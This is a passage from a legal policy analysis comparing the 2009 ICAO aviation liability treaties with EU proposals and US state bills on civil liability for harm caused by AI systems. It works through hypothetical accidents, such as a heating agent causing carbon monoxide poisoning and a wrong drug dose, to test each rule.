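| Anything above 3.3 billion SDR | The operator, if anyone | The operator or its employees contributed to the attack intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result |

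If the losses came to 10 billion SDR, the victims would receive 3.3 billion, or about $4.4 billion, without proving anything about the airline's conduct. They could recover the other 6.7 billion from the airline only by proving intent or recklessness, and the airline would probably go bankrupt long before paying that much.

This nearly reverses Article 21, because the airline pays the excess only if the victims prove something much worse than carelessness. The justification is that a terrorist caused the harm. But an airline that screened its passengers badly is still at fault, and the treaty makes other airlines' passengers pay most of the cost of its carelessness.

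The passengers would pay through the fund's contributions. Airlines would collect a charge for each passenger and each tonne of cargo that left a member state on an international commercial flight, and the fund would have to reach 3 billion SDR within four years. The treaty cannot take effect until its members have at least 750 million departing passengers a year between them. With that many, and ignoring cargo, the charge would be quite small:

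3,000,000,000 ÷ (4 × 750,000,000) = 1 SDR per passenger, or about $1.34

A series of attacks could still exhaust the fund. It cannot collect more than 9 billion SDR in any two consecutive years, though it can borrow. If it reached that ceiling, the member states would have to decide how much to share among the victims of all the attacks in the period.

The treaty also prepares for another collapse of the insurance market like the one in 2001, when governments had to improvise help. If the member states decide that cover is unavailable, or so expensive that air transport in general could not continue, the fund may, for a fee, pay the operators' own layer as well. In the city-centre example, it would then pay the first 300 million SDR in addition to its usual 3 billion.

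The treaty would not automatically cover a repeat of the attacks that led to it. All four aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001 were on domestic flights, and the treaty covers domestic flights only in states that have opted in by declaration.

### What a security system proves under Article 23(4)

In the third layer, Article 23(4) presumes that an operator's senior management was not reckless if the operator proves that it "established and implemented" a system to comply with Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Annex 17 contains ICAO's security standards. The system has to meet them in accordance with the law of the country where the operator has its principal place of business.

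The operator must show that it had put its system into practice, so a written manual alone would not be enough. But it apparently need not prove that every employee followed every rule on the day of the attack.

The presumption against recklessness doesn't shift the burden of proof, because claimants already have to prove recklessness. It probably stops them from using the attack itself as evidence of reckless security, and it could help a judge dismiss a weak claim early. Claimants could presumably still win with strong evidence, such as an email in which the directors rejected a specific warning about the next day's flight.

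The drafting history supports this reading. The International Conference on Air Law's *Draft Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* (2008), which delegates had before them when they met, contained two compliance rules. One was an ordinary presumption, and the other was a safe harbour, which protects a defendant completely if it meets set conditions. Under the safe harbour, a court in a state that had opted in would have had to treat an operator as "conclusively" not reckless if the operator had an audited system that met a standard chosen by that state. The operator would have lost this protection only if the authorities had already found that it was breaking security requirements.

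Airlines wanted a certified safe harbour in return for accepting strict liability for terrorism. The final treaty omits the safe harbour and keeps only the presumption. Two other changes also helped claimants. The draft counted only recklessness by the operator or its senior management, while the final text also counts recklessness by employees. The final text requires only that the reckless act contributed to the event, while the draft required it to be the primary cause apart from the attack itself.

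One change instead reduced what the operator has to prove. The draft required it to show that it had applied its system "in relation to the event", but the final version requires it to show only that it had implemented the system. Ukraine International Airlines lost its case because its general good practice did not extend to the flight in question. Under Article 23(4), evidence of general good practice might be enough.

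But the evidence also has to rebut a much more serious charge than negligence. An airline can be negligent about a danger it never noticed, but recklessness under Article 23 requires knowledge that damage would probably result. If an airline met every requirement of Annex 17 but never asked whether its checks would detect a new kind of weapon, a court might well find it negligent. It would be very hard to call the airline reckless, because its managers did not know that an attack was likely.

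Compliance is therefore good evidence against recklessness, since managers who run a working security system rarely expect it to fail. It is weaker evidence that they took reasonable care, because the requirements may be out of date or may not cover the danger. Article 23(4) is a precedent for using compliance to answer an accusation of recklessness, but it does not support letting an AI developer disprove negligence in the same way.

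The same conference adopted the General Risks Convention, which has no such presumption. One way for an operator to stay within its limit after an ordinary crash is to prove that it was not negligent, and a compliant system is only part of the evidence for that.

The Unlawful Interference Convention is more lenient when an employee is to blame. Under Article 23(3), an operator owes no additional compensation for an employee's part in the attack if it proves that it had an appropriate system for selecting and monitoring staff and used it. If the Germanwings co-pilot had crashed into a town, the crash would probably have counted as unlawful interference, and the airline could have avoided the third layer of compensation by proving that it had and used such a system. The same proof would not have helped the airline against claims by the passengers' families under the Montreal Convention.

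The presumption in Article 23(4) also applies to claims by the fund against an operator, and this use may matter more often. The fund can recover its money from an operator only under the conditions in Article 23, so a compliant system helps protect an airline from a claim of up to 3 billion SDR, even if no victim sues for additional compensation.

### Manufacturers and financiers

Victims of an attack may sue the operator, the fund if necessary, and anyone who committed, organised or financed the attack. They cannot sue anyone else, including the airport, the security contractor and the aircraft's manufacturer. This channels liability much more strictly than the Montreal Convention does.

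The operator and the fund may then seek repayment from others. Article 26 generally limits what they can recover to the amount of insurance the other party could have bought "on a commercially reasonable basis". An airport security company that could have insured itself for 100 million SDR would owe no more than that, even if its guards had let the hijackers through. The fund, but not the operator, can recover more if the company was reckless.

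Article 27 gives manufacturers stronger protection. A manufacturer owes no repayment if it proves that it complied with the mandatory requirements for the design of the aircraft, its engines or its components. After an attack, for example, somebody might argue that a stronger cockpit door or an anti-missile system would have saved the aircraft. The manufacturer could answer that the door met regulators' specifications and that they had not required an anti-missile system. It would not have to show that the requirements were adequate.

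Manufacturers had argued that governments decide how far an aircraft's design should protect it against terrorists, and should be responsible for that decision. This is reasonable where a regulator has considered and decided the question, but less convincing where the manufacturer knew of a weakness and the regulator did not. Article 27 appears to protect the manufacturer even then. The 2008 draft went further and shielded manufacturers from repayment claims about approved designs without expressly requiring them to prove compliance.

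Of all the compliance rules in the two treaties, Article 27 comes closest to a complete defence, but it does not directly reduce victims' compensation. Victims have no claim against the manufacturer anyway, and the operator and the fund pay them the same amount whether or not the manufacturer has to contribute. Article 27 also covers only design. If a factory fitted defective bolts to a door whose design complied, the manufacturer could still owe repayment, within the limit in Article 26. A law that let an AI developer use compliance as a defence against victims' own claims would be a much bigger step.

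Owners, lessors and banks that finance aircraft but do not operate them owe no repayment and don't have to prove anything. The General Risks Convention also protects them from victims' claims. They argued that they only provide credit and have no say in how an airline flies or guards its aircraft.

### The dispute over insurance

Within weeks of the 2001 attacks, IATA and groups representing manufacturers and financiers sent ICAO a draft treaty to limit the industry's liability. They argued that terrorists attack governments, that airlines are among the victims, and that airlines should not be liable for more than they can insure at a reasonable price. The United States had already passed a law limiting liability for the attacks to the insurance in place at the time.

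Airlines wanted a limit that no claimant could break. John Balfour, an aviation lawyer quoted by Wastnage, warned that the early draft obliged airlines to pay victims immediately, which could ruin an airline still waiting for its insurers to pay. Both final treaties require these advance payments only where national law does. Balfour also pointed out that the American government would compensate victims once an airline's insurance ran out, but not every government would. The fund addresses much of that concern for terrorism, but the General Risks Convention has no fund.

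Manufacturers also worried that limits on airline liability would give victims more reason to sue the company that built the aircraft, since victims might not recover all their losses from the airline. The ban on such claims protects manufacturers after a terrorist attack. They can still be sued after an ordinary crash, although the airline's liability is limited only if it proves one of its defences.

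The Aviation Working Group's *Insurance and liability* gives the industry's side of these negotiations. The group, which represents manufacturers, lessors and financiers, says it helped move the rules away from strict liability towards systems that reflect the economics of the risks. Its members clearly stood to benefit, but the practical argument for the change is sound because victims cannot collect more than an airline's insurance and assets will cover.

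The argument proves less than the industry wanted, because the amount of insurance available does not measure how much harm an attack did or determine who should bear it. A cap alone would have left victims with the rest of the loss. The cap in the Unlawful Interference Convention is defensible because of the 3 billion SDR in compensation available above it. The case for a firm cap was much weaker for ordinary crashes, because airlines could already buy cover at reasonable rates. The General Risks Convention does not give them a firm cap.

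### Too few parties to take effect

Each treaty needs 35 parties. ICAO's list for the General Risks Convention, *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties*, shows 12: Bahrain, Benin, the Republic of the Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Eswatini, Gabon, Ghana, Kuwait, Montenegro and Mozambique. Its list for the Unlawful Interference Convention, *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties*, shows 10. Ghana was the most recent state to join either treaty, ratifying both on 4 June 2018.

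ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2025) has no entry for either treaty up to October of that year, and the 2026 list has none up to 10 July. In the same periods, Cambodia, Angola, Saint Lucia, Turkmenistan and Grenada joined the Montreal Convention, so governments have not lost interest in air liability treaties altogether.

The Unlawful Interference Convention is even further from meeting its passenger requirement than from having enough members. Excluding Gabon, its members have declared about 13.4 million passengers a year, less than 2 per cent of the 750 million required. If the fund had to raise 3 billion SDR in four years from those passengers alone, each would pay about 56 SDR, or $75, on top of the fare. In practice, the treaty needs the United States or most EU countries to join, and none of them has.

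There is little direct evidence of why governments have stayed out of the treaties. Soon after the conference, the journal article *The ICAO Conventions on Liability for Third-Party Damage Caused by Aircraft* expressed doubt that they would take effect, because important stakeholders had raised so many issues before and during the negotiations. This shows that there was opposition, but not which objections later kept governments from joining.

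The evidence about the General Risks Convention is better. Aircraft financiers who took part in the negotiations report that most government delegations and industry representatives saw no serious problem with existing law and thought a new treaty on ordinary accidents was neither necessary nor desirable. Countries also disagreed about whether liability should be strict or depend on fault, which made wide acceptance unlikely. A smaller group of states wanted the treaty mainly to help modernise their own laws. The financiers had interests of their own, so their account is not neutral, but the treaty's record since then is consistent with it.

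Some states might also lose by joining. If a country's law already made operators strictly liable without limit, the treaty would reduce its residents' rights, because a careful operator could stop paying at the treaty's threshold. In a country that requires proof of negligence, the treaty would give residents a large new right and airlines a large new liability. ICAO recommends the treaty to governments because it raises the limits of strict liability and can lead to unlimited compensation, benefits that are greatest where existing law is weakest.

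The known objections to the Unlawful Interference Convention concern its terms. Airlines disliked the exceptions to their liability cap and the optional coverage of domestic flights, and they had to weigh the treaty's protection against the new charges on passengers and cargo. These objections plausibly influenced governments with large airlines, but no government has confirmed this.

ICAO told its legal committee that it gave priority to six other treaties in 2023 and 2024, including the Montreal Convention. Neither 2009 treaty appears in ICAO's *Current Information for States on Ratification Matters* (2026), which lists the agreements that its assembly wants states to join. The lack of promotion may have kept the number of ratifications low, or ICAO may have stopped promoting the treaties because few governments wanted them.

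Treaties on ground damage also had weak support well before 2009. A protocol to amend the Rome Convention, signed in 1978, did not come into force until 2002 and has 12 parties, the same number as the General Risks Convention. The older treaties had no two-tier rule, which makes it harder to blame that rule for the failure.

The Aviation Working Group says that neither 2009 treaty has gained support, but the one on terrorism may still prove useful. Another major attack could change governments' minds, as the attacks of 2001 did. But if governments joined only after the attack, it would be too late to help its victims, because the fund cannot use a member state's contributions to pay for an event that happened in that state before the treaty took effect there.

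## European Union proposals: strict liability, caps and presumptions for AI

The European Union has considered strict liability, presumed fault, caps and compulsory insurance for AI, but it has never combined them as Article 21 does. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability with a cap for some AI systems and presumed fault for the rest. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed much less in 2022 and withdrew its proposal in 2025. A revised directive on defective products did become law and covers AI software that reaches the market from 9 December 2026.

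A hypothetical accident helps compare the three texts. A landlord in Lyon uses an AI agent, a model that can act without human approval, to run a building's heating. The agent switches off the boiler room's ventilation while the boiler is running. Carbon monoxide leaks upstairs and leaves a visitor with brain damage and losses of €3 million. The logs show the agent gave the command, but nobody can explain why. The visitor has no contract with the landlord or the agent's developer.

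### The 2020 resolution: two classes of AI system

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) was a resolution without legal force, but it included a complete draft regulation for the Commission to propose. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The draft made frontend and backend "operators" liable. A frontend operator benefits from the system's use and has some control over its risk. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. A developer that hosts and updates its model could fit the backend description, but the draft covered backend operators only where EU product liability law did not.

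The Commission would have kept a complete list of high-risk systems and reviewed it at least every six months. The operator of a listed system would have been strictly liable, even if the operator had exercised due diligence or the system had acted autonomously. An extraordinary outside event (force majeure) would have been a defence, and the victim's own fault would have reduced the award.

In return, the draft capped what the operator had to pay:

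- **Death or injury:** €2 million.
- **Property damage, or serious immaterial harm with a verifiable economic loss:** €1 million.

Everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system had to share these sums. The visitor would receive €2 million of her €3 million if she were the only victim, but €200,000 if she were one of ten people with the same injury. One recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law) defends the low ceiling on the ground that it concerns a single person's harm, which is hard to reconcile with a shared sum. The draft also didn't define "operation". For a model that answers millions of people, the cap's effect would depend heavily on whether an operation meant one conversation or the whole service.

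Operators of listed systems would have had to carry enough insurance to pay up to the caps. Parliament admitted that insurers had little data on AI risks and might struggle to offer suitable policies. It opposed an EU compensation fund paid for with public money, but encouraged member states to set up temporary funds when the damage from a mass accident far exceeded the caps. The 2009 treaty on aviation terrorism, by contrast, would have built up its fund in advance.

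For every system not on the list, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault. The operator could rebut this by proving that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed available updates. Or they could prove that somebody had activated the system without their knowledge, even though they had taken all reasonable precautions. National law would set the amount of compensation, so the draft's caps did not apply.

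Compliance made this defence easier to prove. If the system had a certificate under a voluntary EU scheme, a court would presume that the landlord had taken care in selecting it. The court would also presume care in operating the system if the landlord monitored it regularly and reported irregularities to the manufacturer, and care in maintaining it if the landlord installed every update. A landlord with good records could probably win without knowing why the agent had turned off the ventilation. General good practice of this kind was not a sufficient defence for Ukraine International Airlines.

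The resolution therefore divided cases by the type of system, while Article 21 divides each claim by its amount. The table compares the two approaches for the visitor's €3 million loss, assuming that national law allows full compensation and that the two-tier threshold is €200,000.

| Rule | The operator was careless | Nobody can tell whether the operator took care | The operator proves that it took care |
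|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, listed system | €2 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| Resolution, unlisted system | €3 million | €3 million | €0 |
| Two tiers in each claim | €3 million | €3 million | €200,000 |

If the system was listed, the visitor would be sure of a large sum, but €1 million of her loss would go uncompensated even if the landlord had ignored alarms for a week. The draft preserved claims under contracts and product liability law, but didn't mention an ordinary negligence claim for the amount above the cap. If the system was unlisted, she could end up with nothing. Someone with a €20,000 injury could likewise rely on strict liability only if the system was listed, whereas a two-tier rule would cover the whole loss whatever the system.

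A list has the advantage of reserving strict liability for dangerous uses, but it suits frontier AI badly because the same model may draft letters for one customer and control boilers for another. Parliament partly anticipated mistakes in the list. In its resolution, it proposed strict liability for unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm, with any later listing applying retroactively from the first proven incident. This would help the first victims, but only after the system had harmed others.

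The landlord may also have been the wrong defendant. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), a legal commentary on the EU's AI liability plans, argues that strict liability for every frontend user of a high-risk system, including people with no expertise, may be disproportionate. The landlord could seek repayment from the producer of a defective system, but only after compensating the visitor in full. Article 21 puts this burden on an airline, which is far better able to investigate an accident and insure against it.

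The draft's time limit for claims would suit AI better than the Montreal Convention's. Victims of listed systems had 30 years to claim for death or injury, compared with two years for an airline passenger.

### The 2022 proposal: a presumption about causation

The European Commission adopted neither half of Parliament's scheme. Its *AI Liability Directive* (2022) rejected a reversal of the burden of proof because the extra liability might discourage innovation. The Commission put off strict liability, partly because AI products that could endanger the public at large were not yet widely available, and promised to review the question five years after the directive took effect in national law. In a consultation with 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses that responded thought strict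 liability disproportionate.

The proposal instead dealt with a narrower problem. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the visitor would normally have to prove a chain of events. The developer breached a duty of care, the breach led the agent to switch off the ventilation, and this poisoned her. With an opaque model, the connection between the breach and the agent's command may be impossible to prove. The court would have presumed it under three conditions:

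- The visitor proved that the developer had breached a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the agent's output.
- The visitor proved that the output had caused her injury.

If the agent was a high-risk system under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, only certain breaches by the developer would trigger the presumption. These were breaches of the rules on training data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and failure to correct or withdraw a system that broke the rules. Failing to file documents with a regulator would not trigger the presumption, because it was unlikely to have affected the agent's behaviour.

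Even when the conditions were met, the developer could rebut the presumption by showing that its breach could not have caused the output. With a high-risk system, the developer could also prevent the presumption from arising by showing that the visitor had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. With any other system, the presumption would apply only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

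The proposal also let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. The visitor could ask the court for the agent's test records before suing, if she had first asked the company and it had refused. She had to present enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the court had to limit disclosure to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. If the developer defied the order once she had sued, the court would presume the breach of duty that the records were meant to prove, though the developer could rebut that presumption too.

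Above the threshold, Article 21(2) is much more favourable to claimants because the passenger need not prove a breach. The 2022 proposal would have helped the visitor only after she had proved one, unless the developer withheld evidence. It also guaranteed no minimum payment, so she would have received nothing under it if the developer had complied with every duty or the records were inconclusive.

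Another limit would have excluded many uses of chatbots. According to a recital, the directive did not need to cover harm that followed from a human decision if the AI had only provided information or advice. The directive might therefore not have applied if a doctor prescribed a fatal dose on a model's recommendation. Belgium objected that companies could exploit this by having an employee rubber-stamp the AI's output.

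### Why governments and industry opposed it

The Council of the European Union's *Comments from Member States* (2024) shows that governments disliked the proposal for different reasons. France argued that its civil law had already adapted to new technologies and that its judges could order disclosure and presume causation without a directive. It asked the other states not to resume negotiations. Czechia pointed out that several of its rules required no proof of fault, and feared that a special fault-based rule for AI would overshadow them. Italy would accept the presumption only if it did not become disguised strict liability.

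Other governments thought victims would get too little from the proposal. Belgium called the system too complicated for its benefits, since a claimant still had to prove the breach, the damage and part of the causal link. Latvia worried that fault would be very difficult to prove. The Netherlands supported the aims but was not convinced that the text would deliver the protection it promised. Croatia, by contrast, was content with the presumption. France also questioned why the disclosure rules left out providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, an omission that would have mattered greatly for frontier AI. The AI Act had gained that category since 2022.

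Technology companies mostly argued that the revised rules on defective products made the proposal unnecessary. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE said in its *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024) that nobody had found an example that required more legislation. The insurers' association Insurance Europe wanted the Commission to withdraw the proposal if it added nothing to existing law. Euronews (2024) reported that consumer groups still saw gaps.

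The claim of overlap is fair for many physical injuries, but not for all harm from AI. Product liability law does not cover a landlord who ignores a safety warning about a product that is not defective, nor does it compensate for lost savings or a damaged reputation. In those cases a victim needs national negligence law, which the proposal would have made easier to use. But the critics were right that the proposal was complicated, and its many exceptions would have given defendants many points to dispute.

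The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and published the formal notice on 6 October. It said it foresaw no agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen also argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different states, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The announcement followed a speech in Paris in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation. According to Verfassungsblog, American pressure may have played a part, but the proposal was already in trouble.

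Members of Parliament disagreed about the withdrawal. Kroet (2025) reports in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* that political groups on one committee wanted to continue work on the directive. Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reports that the internal market committee voted 32 to 15 in May 2025 to reject the text. The Commission said it would consider a new proposal or another approach.

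### The revised Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 directive and treats software as a product. A company that develops AI software is therefore a manufacturer, liable without proof of negligence if the software is defective and causes harm that the directive covers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

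The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so the outcome of a case may depend on when a model was released. A major update could bring an older model under the new directive. The recitals in the text published by the Council of the European Union treat a substantial modification, whether through an update or an AI system's continuous learning, as a new supply of the product.

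Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary national laws. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so the visitor in Lyon would claim under the French legislation.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
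- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The victim can also recover the financial losses that follow from these harms, such as lost wages after an injury. Purely financial loss doesn't qualify. The directive offers no remedy if an AI agent sends someone's savings to the wrong account, or if a chatbot falsely accuses a mayor of bribery.

In principle, the visitor must prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Proving this could be as hard as proving negligence, so the directive requires courts to presume a defect in three situations:

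- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence after the visitor has made a plausible claim.
- The visitor shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- The visitor shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

Once the visitor has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. In complex cases, if she would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link even after disclosure, she need only show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and do not require her to explain the AI system's characteristics to show this difficulty. The developer may rebut all of these presumptions.

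The EU's highest court had already helped claimants in similar ways. In 2015, according to Mondaq, it ruled that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. The new directive's recitals apply this reasoning to products from the same production series. It could greatly help claimants in AI cases, because thousands of customers may use identical copies of one model.

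### Breaking safety rules and following them

Breaking a mandatory safety rule hurts a developer's case much more than compliance helps it. Suppose the law required the heating agent to log its actions and the developer left the logging function out. Under the recitals, this specific omission should lead to a presumption of defect, so the developer would have to prove that the agent was safe. The breach must be relevant to the injury, so a missing label on an unrelated feature would not help someone poisoned by carbon monoxide.

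This presumption's usefulness depends on which safety rules are in force. A 2026 regulation postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. A developer can't breach a requirement that does not yet apply, so for now claimants will have to rely more on other safety laws and the other presumptions. Breaching a company's own safety policy would not trigger the presumption either, because only mandatory requirements count.

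A developer that complies with every requirement avoids the presumption based on a breach, but the visitor can still rely on an obvious malfunction or on excessive difficulty. Courts must consider safety requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, but compliance is only one of several factors. Compliance is a complete defence only if it caused the defect. For example, a regulation might require the agent to close every vent when a fire alarm sounds. If closing the vents caused the poisoning, the developer could argue that the law had made the product dangerous.

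This is much narrower than the design defence for aircraft manufacturers in the 2009 treaty on aviation terrorism or the compliance defences in some American AI bills.

A different defence may matter more to frontier developers. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test covers knowledge at release and while the manufacturer still controls the product, so a developer that can still update its model has to keep up with new research. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence and introduce new exclusions for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies them.

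The defence depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, not on whether the developer took care. A diligent developer would still be liable if an established testing method could have revealed the defect, even if it had reasonable grounds for using another, while a careless one could escape liability if no method could have found it. Since nobody can test a frontier model against every situation, developers will probably rely on this defence often. Claimants can reply that, according to the recitals, manufacturers should remain liable when they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile the defence with the recitals.

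In other respects the directive resembles the upper tier of Article 21. It sets no cap on damages and bars national law and contracts from limiting what the victim can recover. If the landlord's carelessness contributed to the accident, the developer still owes the visitor the full amount and must pursue the landlord separately. If another company built the agent on the developer's model, the visitor could sue both companies, provided the model itself was defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative. Unlike the Montreal Convention, the directive does not require insurance.

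National parliaments cannot make these rules stricter or more lenient, but they may keep liability rules based on something other than a defect. An EU country that wanted a two-tier rule for AI would therefore probably have to make the developer liable for harm its model caused, whether or not the model was defective.

### Who would have to prove what in Lyon

The table sets out the visitor's position under each text, with the same €200,000 threshold for a rule based on Article 21.

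| Rule | Main defendant | What the visitor proves | How the defendant avoids or limits payment | Most she can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 resolution, listed system | Landlord | The agent caused her injury | Proves force majeure | €2 million |
| 2020 resolution, unlisted system | Landlord | The agent caused her injury | Proves care in choosing, installing, monitoring and updating it | €3 million |
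| 2022 proposal | Developer or landlord | A relevant breach, its likely influence on the agent, and that the agent's command injured her | Shows that the breach did not lead to the command | €3 million |
| Product Liability Directive | Developer | A defect and its causal link to her injury, with the help of presumptions | Rebuts the presumptions or proves a defence, such as an undiscoverable defect | €3 million |
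| Rule based on Article 21 | Developer | The agent caused her injury | Proves that it was not negligent, and pays €200,000 | €3 million |

On these facts, the Product Liability Directive would probably help her most of the three European texts. Switching off the ventilation while a boiler is burning looks like an obvious malfunction, and carbon monoxide poisoning is a typical result. The court could therefore presume both the defect and causation, even though nobody knew why the agent had done it. Under the 2022 proposal, the same gap in the evidence could have defeated her claim unless she found a breach of duty.

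She would still have no guaranteed minimum. If the developer proved that nobody could have discovered the defect, it would owe her nothing, whereas a rule based on Article 21 would give her at least €200,000.

The directive would help less with a subtler failure. If a chatbot gave a patient plausible but wrong advice about a medicine and she suffered a stroke, the developer might argue that the public knows chatbots make mistakes and is not entitled to expect perfect answers. A warning on the screen would not by itself make a defective product safe, but the patient would still have to show that a defect was at least likely. A lower tier based on Article 21 would relieve her of that burden only if its trigger was easier to prove than a defect. The passenger in the Altenrhein case lost solely because the Convention's trigger was not met.

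## United States bills that protect AI developers who follow safety rules

Under the EU's revised product liability rules, a developer can comply with every safety requirement and still have to pay damages. Several American bills instead offered AI developers legal protection in return for certification, published safety documents or technical disclosure. Only California's has become law, after legislators removed almost all of the protection. Unlike the Montreal Convention, none of the bills guarantees the victim a first payment.

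A medical error shows how much the bills differ. Suppose a doctor asks an AI model how much of a drug to give a child. The answer is ten times too high, the doctor doesn't notice, and the child suffers kidney damage with losses of $1 million. Under a two-tier rule with a threshold of $200,000, the developer would owe $200,000 if it proved it was not negligent, and $1 million if it could not.

### California SB 813: from a full defence to a piece of evidence

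In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed that private bodies certify AI models and applications. California's attorney general would have chosen these bodies after reviewing their plans for checking that developers took "heightened care" and followed best practice. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), which analyses the version of 26 March 2025, a certificate in force when the harm occurred would have provided a complete defence to any claim for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

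The committee read the defence as also protecting companies that deployed a certified product and people who used it, even if they were negligent. The child could then have recovered nothing from the developer, the clinic or the doctor. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in the certified self-driving software it uses and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family would have had no claim against the company or the developer.

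The committee also warned that certifiers would compete for clients and so have a reason to lower their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, counted itself among the few bodies likely to qualify as certifiers. Consumer Attorneys of California, which also opposed the bill, argued that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care, and that victims should not lose their rights because a certifier had set a poor standard.

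The California Chamber of Commerce objected that terms in the bill such as "heightened care" were too vague, and the technology association TechNet objected that industry would have too little say in the certifying bodies. The bill's supporters included academics and civil society experts, who argued that AI changes too fast for traditional government agencies and that independent experts could set strong standards without blocking innovation.

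At the hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Deployers and users lost their protection. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to none. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the same presumption in the version of 1 May. The presumption was weak, because a victim could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Anyone who sues for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, so a certificate would have changed little. The presumption also would not have protected developers against product liability claims that do not depend on carelessness.

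SB 813 then stalled. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said a new version would change the type of legal protection companies received. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the January 2026 text and mentions no benefit in court. TechNet, which had also opposed the version that offered near-total immunity, complained that the new scheme "lacks clear incentives".

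The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor's examination of a system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the system caused harm. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could do roughly this without a new law. The clause does not require the audit to be favourable, so victims may be able to use a critical audit against the developer.

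Audits remain voluntary under the California law. A company may pay its auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the findings. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving auditors, so the clause may not affect a lawsuit for some time.

### Ohio HB 628: a presumption against the victim

Fathom has promoted independent verification in other states too. Fathom says Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme. Ohio's HB 628, which Representative Ty Mathews introduced in December 2025, would protect defendants more strongly than the presumption that California dropped.

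Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, explains the scheme for Ohio's legislators. The attorney general would license private organisations to check how well AI models control specific risks. If a victim's injury arose from a risk that the organisation had checked, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable. To overcome this, the victim would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil courts normally require, of two things:

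- **Misconduct.** The defendant acted intentionally, wilfully or recklessly, misled the organisation, broke a commitment or condition on which the verification depended, concealed newly discovered risks or ignored an order to correct a problem.
- **Causation.** This misconduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a sufficiently direct one.

Ordinary negligence is not on the list. If the developer of the dosing model had tested it carelessly but told the verifier the truth and met all of the verifier's requirements, the child would receive nothing from the developer. This goes further than reversing Article 21(2), because the victim would have to prove something worse than negligence, and to a higher standard. The Annex 17 presumption for airline security is far narrower, since it protects only against a claim of recklessness.

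HB 628 provides for serious outside checks. The verifier would have to keep monitoring the model and withdraw its approval if the developer stopped cooperating. If an approved model caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, the attorney general would have to revoke the verifier's licence. But these checks would not compensate the victim. The presumption depends on whether the model had approval at the time of the injury, so withdrawing approval afterwards would not restore the victim's claim.

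Ohio's *House Bill 628* had its first two committee hearings in March 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, 2026), and Fathom testified in favour at the second.

### Illinois SB 3444: immunity for the largest disasters

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed Illinois SB 3444 in February 2026. It would have shielded developers only from liability for "critical harm". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the text of the bill, defines this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm also has to come about in one of two ways:

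- Somebody creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts with no meaningful human intervention, and its conduct would be a crime if a human had done the same.

A developer would have owed nothing for such a disaster, even if it had been negligent, as long as it had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents. These were a safety and security protocol, which the developer also had to follow until it released the model, and a transparency report summarising its risk assessments.

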